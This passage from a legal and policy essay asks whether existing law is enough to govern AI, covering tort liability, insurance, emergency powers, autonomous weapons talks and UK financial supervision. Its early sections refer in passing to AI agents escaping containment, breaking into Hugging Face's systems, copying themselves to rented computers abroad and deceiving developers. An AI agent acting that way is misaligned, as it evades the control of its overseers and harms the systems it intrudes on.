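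These laws do more about the other factors. Incident reports give officials information that only the developers had before. A published plan should also help claimants, because a company that broke its own plan will struggle to persuade a jury that it was careful. In the formula, the laws raise *q* but don't change *A*. They are also cheap to administer because officials have only a handful of developers to watch.

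Some information about incidents may still be missing. SB 53 counts the loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face harmed computer systems, so it would probably qualify only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed failures to contain AI agents that summer. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI (2026) responded that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting with a power to investigate.

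### The Senate's answer

After those incidents, some American senators from both parties pushed to impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced AI models when the systems are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act, Durbin and Hawley's product liability bill, would mainly help people who sue for damages.

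Civil liability of this kind could raise *q* considerably, since a company that releases an agent could no longer argue that no existing offence or duty quite fits. But it would not help if the damage exceeded the company's assets. Criminal liability could help then, because an executive can go to prison whether or not the company can pay. However, prosecutors ordinarily have to prove a guilty state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, and an engineer who sincerely misjudged a model's abilities may not have had one. Making it a crime to cause harm without any fault would solve that problem, but it might drive careful people out of the industry.

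Someone who thought a disaster was coming could also ask a judge to prevent it. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* reports that lawyers doubt this would work. A private plaintiff in federal court has to show a concrete injury that is actual or imminent, and a one-in-1,000 risk to everybody doesn't easily meet that test. Attorneys general have more latitude, and several have asked state courts to pause OpenAI's testing. But those cases are based on allegations of deception or nuisance, and no court has yet granted a pause.

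### Making companies pay for the near miss

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote the LawAI comments, proposed a way to keep liability useful when the worst outcome is too large to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he suggested that courts charge companies for the risk of that outcome whenever a smaller accident reveals it. The victim of the accident would receive ordinary compensation plus *punitive damages*, a sum above the actual loss, to reflect the uninsurable harm that the company's conduct could have caused.

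Suppose the $1 billion company's carelessness also creates a one-in-50 chance each year of a $50 million accident. If the $10 billion disaster happened, $9 billion of the loss would go unpaid, so the expected unpaid loss is $9 million a year. Dividing that by the one-in-50 chance gives punitive damages of $450 million for the smaller accident. The company now expects to pay $10 million a year for smaller accidents and $1 million for the disaster, which equals society's total expected loss. If the $3 million safety measure halves both risks, it saves the company an expected $5.5 million a year, so the company buys it.

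The calculation depends on smaller accidents being fairly common. If they happened less than about once in 100 years, the award, like damages for the disaster itself, would exceed the company's assets. If a kind of failure gave no warning, there would be no earlier case in which to make the award. Weil's approach therefore suits agents that break into one company's servers before any breaks into a power grid. It is less useful against a model that behaves well until a single disastrous misuse.

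American courts might also refuse to make such awards. Most states reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a limit Weil would remove. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in this example is nine times the loss, but it would be about ninety times the loss if the smaller accident had cost $5 million. The Court held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that juries may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and Weil's award depends on harm to outsiders that never happened. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster from expert testimony, with no record of past disasters to go on.

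Weil thinks the current rules give companies too little reason to be careful and wants judges or legislators to change them. His proposal therefore doesn't support the sufficiency claim, even though it relies on an institution that already exists.

### Insurance

An insurer can supply the money a company lacks. If the company in the example had to insure against the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be about $10 million a year, before the insurer's costs and profit. An insurer that could verify the safety measure would charge about $5 million less, so the company would buy the measure for $3 million.

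The company would not buy that policy voluntarily, because it would spend $10 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $1 million, and most of the benefit would go to strangers. Requiring the purchase would take a new rule that applies before harm occurs. Weil and colleagues regard insurance as a complement to clear tort liability, since a company has no reason to insure against damages it would never owe. They also warn against safe harbours in tort law, because nobody yet knows which practices are good enough. The safe harbours that Fruits and colleagues proposed are for discrimination, where established statistical tests make the risk of a mistake much smaller.

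Insurers also have to be willing to cover the risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that insurers including Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. A catastrophe that has never happened is hard to price, and one that hit thousands of customers at once could bankrupt the insurer as well.

Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each large American reactor must carry private insurance, now $500 million, and the operators jointly cover a larger accident up to roughly $16 billion in total. The Act caps their liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any damage beyond it. Operators also need a licence and must admit federal inspectors. The industry has for decades combined liability, compulsory insurance and rules set in advance, an approach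 that Shavell's model supports.

### Emergency powers

Governments can also act without a lawsuit or a new statute. In the United States, the Communications Act lets the president close or take over communications facilities in a war or certain emergencies, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions linked to a foreign threat. British ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, though the regulations lapse after 30 days. These laws are technology-neutral, and governments can use them even if the company responsible could not pay for the harm. A government could try to use some of them to cut off a dangerous AI system that was spreading, which is a serious argument against the view that existing law offers only compensation.

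President Biden used one such power to require information in advance. His October 2023 order on AI made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. It needed no new statute because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies for national defence. President Trump revoked the order about fifteen months later, in January 2025, so developers had no reporting duty under it when their agents began escaping in 2026.

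Emergency powers are useful only to officials who know what is happening and have the staff to respond. LawAI's essay *Radical Optionality* makes this argument. It recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal authorities that governments might need, because this capacity takes years to build and governments cannot start once the danger is obvious. People who favour waiting in order to keep options open should accept much of this, since waiting is worth little if the government could not act later.

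Speed matters less if the authorities can reverse what has happened. They can shut down a model running in a few known data centres with a single order to each. If thieves have copied the model, or an agent has copied itself to rented computers in several countries, the authorities would first have to find every copy.

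## Unclear standards: the laws of war and autonomous weapons

Nobody can reverse an attack that kills the wrong people, and after most attacks no court decides whether the commander obeyed the law. Soldiers therefore need to know beforehand what the law requires. The *standard* premise, that existing law gives a clear and correct answer, matters more to them than it did to Jake Moffatt, who could take his dispute to a tribunal.

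Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. In a June 2026 paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, warns that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when or where. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and restricts particular weapons through separate protocols.

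The governments discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva accept that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons. In 2019 they included this in a set of guiding principles, which also keep humans responsible for decisions about using the weapons, according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. But they still disagree about whether a person has to approve each strike, because the rules they all accept were written for weapons that a person aimed.

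### What the rules require of a person

Most of the relevant rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Turkey never joined it, although the United States accepts the basic duties to spare civilians as customary law that binds everyone.

Under the rule of *distinction*, an army may attack only military objectives, such as soldiers, weapons and buildings that the enemy is using, and never civilians. The protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. This wording plainly refers to people, but the protocol leaves open how they verify the target, so a commander may rely on radar, a scout or, arguably, a program that classifies images. It also sets no limit on the time between the check and the strike, even though an objective has to be military "in the circumstances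 ruling at the time". A truck that was carrying ammunition when it was checked in the morning may be carrying families when it is struck at noon.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit, so international judges have looked at what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. A program can estimate how many people are in a building, but somebody has to decide how many civilian deaths destroying a radar station would justify. An engineer who set that number months earlier would be deciding for attacks she knew nothing about. The protocol places the duty to make this judgment on those who decide to launch the attack.

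The rule of *precaution* requires constant care to spare civilians. An army must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This suggests that somebody should keep watching after the launch. However, the protocol does not clearly require the weapon to have a radio link, and without one, nobody would find out that the attack should be stopped.

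The protocol also requires *legal reviews*. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, stresses that this review is already a legal obligation. Government lawyers carry it out, so people do make this judgement, but they make it before any attack and don't assess specific attacks. No outside body checks the answer, and the state need not publish it. A review may also go out of date when the software changes. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the American and French delegations both listed the review of modified systems among the questions governments had yet to settle.

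The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". A rifle shot lands about a second after the decision to fire. For an autonomous weapon, "attack" could mean the launch or each separate strike, and what the three battlefield rules require depends on which meaning applies.

### A six-hour search

Suppose a commander plans to send a munition to circle over a valley for up to six hours, find a missile launcher and destroy it. The munition has no radio link. The valley's only village is empty because everyone fled the night before, so she expects no civilian deaths and launches the munition at six in the morning. The families return at ten. Shortly before noon, the munition finds a launcher parked beside the village well and destroys it, killing fifteen people queuing for water.

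The commander's judgement at launch was reasonable on the facts she had, but if the attack was the strike rather than the launch, nobody made the required judgement.

Defenders of existing law can reasonably reply that a careful commander has to consider how the valley might change in six hours. If there is a 10 percent chance in each hour that the families return, the chance that they are back is 10 percent after one hour and 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent, after six. If a strike would kill fifteen people once they were back, it would kill 1.5 people on average after one hour and about seven after six. The existing rule could therefore lead the commander to limit the search to an hour, without any new treaty.

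But the protocol does not specify how to treat uncertainty. Even after six hours, the most likely outcome is an empty village, at 53 percent. A commander who plans for the most likely outcome expects no deaths, while one who averages over the possible outcomes expects seven. Lawyers could defend either reading of "expected", so two armies could train their officers conscientiously and still disagree about whether the commander may launch.

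Governments have faced this problem before, with land mines. An artillery shell lands within a minute or two, so the situation at the target seldom changes before it hits, but a mine can wait for years. The rule of distinction already covered mines, but in 1996 governments agreed, in an amended CCW protocol, that at least 90 percent of the anti-personnel mines an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. Nobody could have derived that 30-day limit from the rule of distinction. Unlike a mine, which explodes under anyone, the munition can recognise a launcher. But it cannot recognise that people have returned to the village, and a limit on search time would reduce that danger in the same way.

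The governments' working definition of these weapons depends on who chooses the target. On 4 September 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the CCW's expert group, said he understood it to distinguish between attackers picking out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, and attackers giving the weapon a category to choose from, according to a United Nations transcript. The commander gave the munition a category, missile launchers, so it counts as autonomous. The governments have therefore roughly agreed on which weapons raise the problem, but not on what the commander must do about it.

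### What governments and the Red Cross want

Russia called existing regulation sufficient in 2021 and has not changed its position. At the preparatory meeting it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript. It accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide how that control is exercised. The commander's own army would then decide whether six hours without a radio link counts as control, and a state is unlikely to fall short of a standard it sets for itself.

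The American position is more developed. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* holds that the rules on attacks impose duties on people, and that a weapon does not have to make legal judgments itself. For example, a commander must judge whether it is lawful to use a munition in a particular valley for six hours, and the munition only has to perform as she expects. In 2023 the United States and six allies proposed draft articles that spelled out what existing law already forbids. At the September meeting, the American delegation asked for more time to set out in detail how the existing rules apply, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

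That programme is sensible, but the United States was in effect conceding that existing law is enough only once governments have finished explaining it, and they had already spent twelve years on this. Such an explanation would resemble a regulator's guidance. American lenders who ignore the reasoning in a regulator's circular may face a lawsuit, but an army that ignores an agreed reading of the protocol risks much less.

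The ICRC says existing law restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers". It would ban those with unpredictable effects and those that target people directly. For the rest, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration, scale and situations of use. The commander could still send a munition after missile launchers under these limits, but probably not for six hours over a valley with a village in it.

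The proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people has a practical justification and an ethical one. The practical justification is that a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes unlawful to attack, and a sensor may not detect the change. The ethical justification is an objection to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines, which would remain even if the sensors were perfect and every rule were clear. Supporters need to defend the ban as new law, because it would also rule out uses that existing law probably allows, such as attacks on soldiers in a trench far from any civilians.

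Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on new rules (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). Most supporters of a protocol favour two tiers, with bans on some weapons and restrictions on others. Austria's main legal argument is that without new rules, countries may interpret the law in many different ways, as the two armies above would. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept one that mixed binding and political commitments.

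Singapore also hopes for binding rules but warned that a premature treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build these weapons. India worries about stigmatising the technology. Turkey opposes a treaty altogether. It joined the September consensus only after stating that the report's references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Austria accepted the same wording, so the two states could still give the commander opposite advice despite agreeing on the text.

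### When nobody intended the deaths

The people at the well had done nothing to make themselves targets, and their families would want to know who is responsible. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Russia has joined, it is a war crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. The commander did not know this. Some international judges have accepted recklessness as sufficient for guilt in attacks on civilians, so she might be guilty if she had known about the 47 percent and ignored it. If she simply failed to think about it, she was negligent, which is not usually a war crime. A general can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but the munition did not commit a crime.

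Russia says the official who orders the system's use is responsible. Defenders of existing law can add that the difficulty of holding someone responsible is not unique to machines. In October 2015 the crew of an American aircraft mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and fired on it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined sixteen people but prosecuted none of them, and the general in charge explained that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts. A state is also responsible for any breach of the law by its armed forces, even if nobody proves intent.

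The opposing answer is that autonomy leaves a gap. According to in den Bosch's summary of this view, reported by Le Poidevin (2026) in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, the law places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines. State responsibility does not fill the gap as easily as it seems to. It depends on a breach, so the families would first have to show that the attack was the strike and not the launch. They would also need a court. Foreign states are usually immune from suit over what their armies do in war, a rule that the International Court of Justice upheld in 2012 even for Nazi massacres.

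Kunduz is good evidence that the gap is older than autonomous weapons. Investigators there could at least question the crew about what they saw. After the strike on the well, investigators would depend on whatever the munition had recorded. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed a sentence in a draft from the Geneva talks stating that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. That sentence is true, but it does not identify who is responsible. Duties to limit the search time and to keep records would help more, because investigators could prove that an officer had broken them without proving what she intended. An army could adopt such duties on its own, but it would need a treaty to impose them on its enemies.

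### Blinding lasers

Governments have disagreed before about whether to ban a new weapon that existing law already covered. By the 1980s, several armies were developing lasers that could damage an enemy's gunsights or eyes. The existing law was a general ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

In 1988 the US Army's lawyers reviewed lasers for use against soldiers and found them lawful. They reasoned that blinding a soldier with a laser was no worse than what the law already allowed, since bullets and shell fragments also blind people, and that it would be strange if an army could kill an enemy soldier but not blind him.

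Sweden and the ICRC wanted a ban on blinding lasers. Between 1989 and 1991, the ICRC brought together doctors, military experts and lawyers, and drew attention to what it means to live with permanent, untreatable blindness. The US Defense Department dropped its opposition in September 1995. The following month, the CCW's members adopted a protocol that bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Lasers that blind someone accidentally, such as rangefinders, remain lawful.

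Every part of existing law worked in this case. A general rule covered the weapon, and competent lawyers reviewed it before soldiers used it and gave a clear answer. Governments then decided that the answer was wrong. Legal review can only establish whether a weapon complies with the rules, so it cannot settle whether the rules should allow that weapon.

The ICRC cites the protocol as proof that early regulation works, but this is harder to establish. Armies had little need to blind people and might have lost interest in the weapons even without a ban. The lasers were also easy to define and not yet in wide use. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are a broad category that armies value highly, and the ICRC itself says they are already a reality. The precedent is therefore strong evidence that existing law can be clear and still unacceptable, but weaker evidence that a ban on autonomous weapons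 would hold.

### The talks from 2014 to 2026

The CCW's members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings from 2014 and created a formal expert group in 2016 (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). Their review conference in December 2021 told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Stop Killer Robots called this shockingly short of what was needed after eight years of talks.

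In 2023 the members gave the group a narrower task: to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations (2025)). The group could therefore draft rules without deciding whether they would be binding. It met for 30 days over the next three years, working from a draft that in den Bosch kept revising. The December 2025 version, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), repeated the established rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution, and added a requirement of "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

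Whether that requirement seemed to be new law came to depend on where it appeared in the draft. In early 2026, Robert in den Bosch moved it from the part about existing obligations to the part about obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter from a disarmament group. The move made it look less like an explanation of what the laws of war already require of a commander and more like an addition to them.

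Support for a treaty was growing outside the group. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025)). The resolution only called on the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation", although campaigners sometimes treat votes like this as a measure of support for a treaty. The number of governments that said they wanted to negotiate is a better measure. It was 42 in September 2025. A year later it was 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members, by the count Human Rights Watch reports.

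The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. The report defines autonomous weapons and affirms that compliance with the law requires control and human judgement. In den Bosch called it a monumental result. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States had insisted on removing references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the *Washington Post*, reports that they also removed a requirement for humans to review targets chosen by AI.

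In the commander's case, the deleted duty to review targets would have put a person in charge of the strike shortly before noon, and the deleted traceability rule would have left investigators a record. The report still requires states to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects, in den Bosch told the preparatory meeting.

*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a summary of the *Post*'s article for China's Xinhua news agency, adds that the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. Some of the deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered a revision of that directive in June, but the government had not published a new one by late September. National policy can fill gaps in the law, but a government can withdraw it, much as the American agencies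 did with their guidance on AI.

The CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, considered a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was scaled back. Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, but news agencies report the same outcome.

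Negotiators bargained over whether existing law is enough. By Thursday evening, the draft said the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" the law, with new rules only "where necessary". This wording settled nothing about the commander, but both sides could claim it. Negotiators who think the law is sufficient can accept a text that codifies it, and those who want time limits on searches can hope that the limits will prove necessary.

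Russia still objected to the word "negotiate". Early on Saturday morning the majority gave up the promise of a protocol, then the reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and finally "negotiate". The conference decided that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years, and left the instrument's legal force undecided. "Elaborate" was also the verb used in 2021, but "an instrument" went further than that year's "possible measures". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can regulate (AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)).

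### The argument and the veto

Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, points out that the consensus rule lets individual great powers block decisions. The 70 members who wanted negotiations in September were 55 percent of the total. That was enough for a simple majority but short of the 86 needed for two-thirds, a common threshold at treaty conferences. Supporters had reached two-thirds by November if no more than twelve of the 98 states were outside the CCW. Under either a simple-majority or a two-thirds rule, the conference would probably have launched negotiations.

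Russia also used the rule in disputes unrelated to whether existing law is enough. In November 2024 it withheld agreement on the rules of procedure because it wanted to restrict campaign groups and other observers, so members had to hold their annual meeting informally (Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). It raised procedural objections again at the November 2026 conference, and delegates had to cancel some formal sessions, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

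The consensus rule does not fully explain the lack of a treaty on autonomous weapons. CCW members banned blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995, because the United States had by then dropped its opposition. States can also negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of bans on land mines and cluster munitions did when they concluded treaties in 1997 and 2008 without the United States, Russia or China. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have so far stayed in the CCW, partly because they share Singapore's view that a treaty without the main producers would achieve little. Majority voting would not make those producers join.

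It is harder to tell how much the sufficiency claim contributed to the resistance. If Russia and the United States believed that existing law was enough, they had little to lose from a text that repeated it. Yet Brazil complained that the September report failed to recognise even obligations that derive from existing law, in particular the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. This suggests that the resistance was partly meant to preserve freedom of action. It also has a respectable legal explanation. Turkey feared that others would treat the agreed wording as customary law binding on states that had never joined Additional Protocol I. A government with that concern could object to the text even if it thought existing law was sufficient.

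Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia would probably have refused in November whatever anyone said about existing law, so its veto deserves most of the blame for that failure. The argument that existing law is enough probably had more effect on the United States, whose proposals since 2023 have been about how existing rules apply, and on the wording that everyone else had to bargain over. It gave governments that opposed a treaty a principled reason, and for years it let the talks keep restating rules that nobody disputed. How much harm the delay did depends on how armies used these weapons in the meantime and whether a treaty would have restrained them.

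## Supervision: financial regulators and AI

The claim that existing law is enough to govern AI should be strongest in finance, because the authorities don't have to wait for a harmed customer to work out what happened to her. A British bank needs a licence before it can take deposits, its supervisors can demand records without suing, and a named manager is responsible for each part of the business.

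Much of this strength comes from rules set in advance. Britain wrote its rules on senior managers after the 2008 banking crisis, and American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit since the 1970s. If such rules control AI well, that supports relying on existing law in other fields that have licences and inspectors. The support is weaker in fields like companion chatbots, where a company could start operating without anyone's permission.

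### The Consumer Duty

Since July 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, mostly ordinary members of the public. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals. The Duty covers a product's design and price, what customers understand about it and the support they get afterwards. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* suggests the Duty could push firms to be open about their use of AI and to make sure their systems do not discriminate against vulnerable customers.

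Suppose a lender replaces staff with an AI assistant that can offer customers who have fallen behind on their payments either a free payment break or an expensive new loan. With staff, 5 percent of vulnerable customers took the loan, or 75 out of 1,500. With the assistant, 8 percent do, or 120. In a lawsuit, each of the 120 would have the same difficulty as the applicants who could not show that a bank's screening tool was the reason they were denied a loan, because the chance that she took the loan because of the assistant is only three in eight. Under the Duty, the lender has to decide beforehand what results it expects, compare results across groups of customers and put things right when they go wrong. It can do this without knowing which 45 people took the loan because of the assistant.

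David Geale, the FCA's executive director for payments and digital finance, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that he did not expect his supervisors to examine individual models, because "they are not coders" (*Oral evidence*, 2025). He said they can look at what a firm designed a product to do, what the product actually does, what controls the firm has in place and what customers complain about. This approach suits opaque systems well, because supervisors can notice that vulnerable customers are getting a worse deal without having to explain how a neural network works.

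Supervision under existing rules depends on firms having checked their own AI systems. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of 196 firms, 105 of which answered the full questionnaire. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 94 percent of those 105 had firmwide policies or standards on AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. Similar shares reported periodic reviews or tests for data leaks. Some of the systems only write code or summarise documents, so this doesn't show that half the firms are breaching the Consumer Duty. But supervisors cannot assume that the evidence they would ask for exists.

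The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, asked Geale what would happen if bad data got into a model. He did not think the FCA "would be able to spot a rogue piece of data", but it would notice bad outcomes and expect the firm to find the cause. Some customers would have been harmed by then, as they are under after-the-fact liability, although a supervisor watching results should notice sooner than a court.

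The word "foreseeable" also causes difficulty. *FCA Board Focuses on AI*, by Davis, Maclean and colleagues, reports that the FCA's own board asked how anyone could "foresee harm" from AI. On a strict reading, a lender that installs a system it cannot predict can foresee that the system will sometimes go wrong. On a lenient reading, the lender has to anticipate only the mistakes a careful firm would have thought of. The strict reading would protect customers better, but it might keep firms from using systems that make fewer mistakes than their staff.

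Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but they can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay. The FCA can also make firms compensate whole groups of customers. In October 2025 it proposed that car lenders repay an average of about £700 per loan on some 14 million loans because they had not properly disclosed commissions. This is a far better remedy than individual lawsuits for large numbers of small losses, but it is slow, since some of the loans dated from 2007.

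### Someone on the hook

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. A regulator must approve a person before she takes a senior job, and a written statement sets out what she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, regulators can fine or ban her, but they must prove that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The certification part covers less senior staff who could do serious damage, including anyone who approves the use of a trading algorithm. Firms must check every year that these people are fit for their jobs.

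An AI system cannot hold any of these positions, so the manager whose area it runs in is responsible for it. "Somebody is on the hook," Geale told the committee. That person could be the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the head of the business unit that uses the system.

Regulators have already used the regime to fine a manager over a technology failure. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not made sure that the bank obtained enough assurance that its supplier was ready. The PRA did not need a special rule about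 computer migrations, and a manager who takes an AI vendor's word that its model is safe could face a similar case. But the fine came five years after the failure, and regulators have fined few people under the regime.

Regulators may find it harder to prove that a senior manager failed to take reasonable steps when AI is involved. Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea in 2016 and left the burden with the regulator. The regulator therefore has to show what more the manager should have done, which is difficult if nobody in the industry knows. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the committee that only 34 percent of managements felt they fully understood the models they were using.

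Lawyers have tried to spell out what "reasonable steps" means in practice. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) advises firms to make someone clearly responsible for approving uses of AI, managing model and data risks, overseeing suppliers and keeping services running. Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* adds that a firm should be able to show who owns a process, who approved it and how the firm monitors errors and bias. A manager who did all this would probably not be held personally responsible even if the system harmed customers. That seems fair to the manager, and it is a good reason to have the Consumer Duty as well, because the Duty binds the firm whether or not any individual was careless.

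### The Treasury Committee's objection

The FCA held that these regimes gave it "enough regulatory bite" over AI without new rules. Geale argued that prescriptive rules miss things when technology moves quickly. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, told MPs that firms adopting a new tool benefit from knowing that regulators' expectations have not changed. He added that "technology agnostic is not technology blind", and did not rule out specific measures if AI created a new kind of risk.

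The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, criticised financial regulators for a wait-and-see approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. About three-quarters of financial firms were already using AI. Customers might not be able to find out why a model had refused them credit or insurance, and firms that used AI to tailor products might shut out disadvantaged people. Consumers were also getting financial guidance from general chatbots that the Financial Conduct Authority did not supervise. Firms were unsure how the rules on senior managers applied to models that those managers could not explain, and many depended on a few American technology companies. Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, said "I do not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI incident.

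Most of this evidence was about potential harm. The committee did not show that AI had already hurt large numbers of bank customers, and the regulators could fairly have said so. But they had told MPs that they had limited insight into firms' models, so they were not in a strong position to reassure anyone.

The committee's recommendations were modest given its harsh verdict, and none required a new AI statute. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how the consumer rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need. It also wanted the regulators to run stress tests with AI scenarios, and the Treasury to use a power Parliament had granted in 2023 to place important technology suppliers under supervision. MPs thought the regulators had been too slow to use the powers they already had.

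Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarises the replies, which the committee published on 16 April. The Treasury repeated that existing rules required firms to manage the risks of technology, including AI. The Bank denied taking a wait-and-see approach. In 2023 it had issued principles, written with AI in mind, on managing the risks of models, and the PRA had made AI one of its supervisory priorities for 2026. The Financial Policy Committee had also asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. The FCA cited a 2024 document explaining how its framework applied to AI, and a testing service where firms could experiment. Eight days later it published findings from its work with around 140 firms, without adding new expectations. The firms reported that it was a "challenge" to judge whether a supplier's use of AI fitted their own limits on risk (MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges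 overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026)).

### Whether guidance closed the gap

In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, which it had commissioned in January on how AI would change retail finance into the 2030s. The review called the British framework a "credible foundation", according to HSF Kramer. But Freshfields (2026) reports that the review expected growing pressure on several parts of the framework, including the Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers, as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) explains that both regimes would stay as they were, and that the FCA would review the limits of its own powers within three to six months. The review also recommended that the FCA use AI agents in its own supervision and develop a public-interest AI service to help people understand their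 finances, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change in retail financial* (2026). This position was more guarded than "enough regulatory bite", because it treated the framework as adequate for now, provided the FCA kept adapting it.

LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that firms liked the absence of AI-specific rules but had struggled to apply existing rules to new situations. Some members of the industry group TheCityUK wanted non-binding examples, while others wanted the FCA to clarify only problems for which it had evidence, according to the group's submission to the Mills Review, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*.

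On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, drawn from its supervision and its work with firms testing AI. They covered the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep services going when something fails). The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect enforcement to follow, because the FCA has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms. Supervisors found these failings without waiting for victims to sue, which supports the claim that existing law is enough, but the number of firms involved suggests that the existing rules may be too weak.

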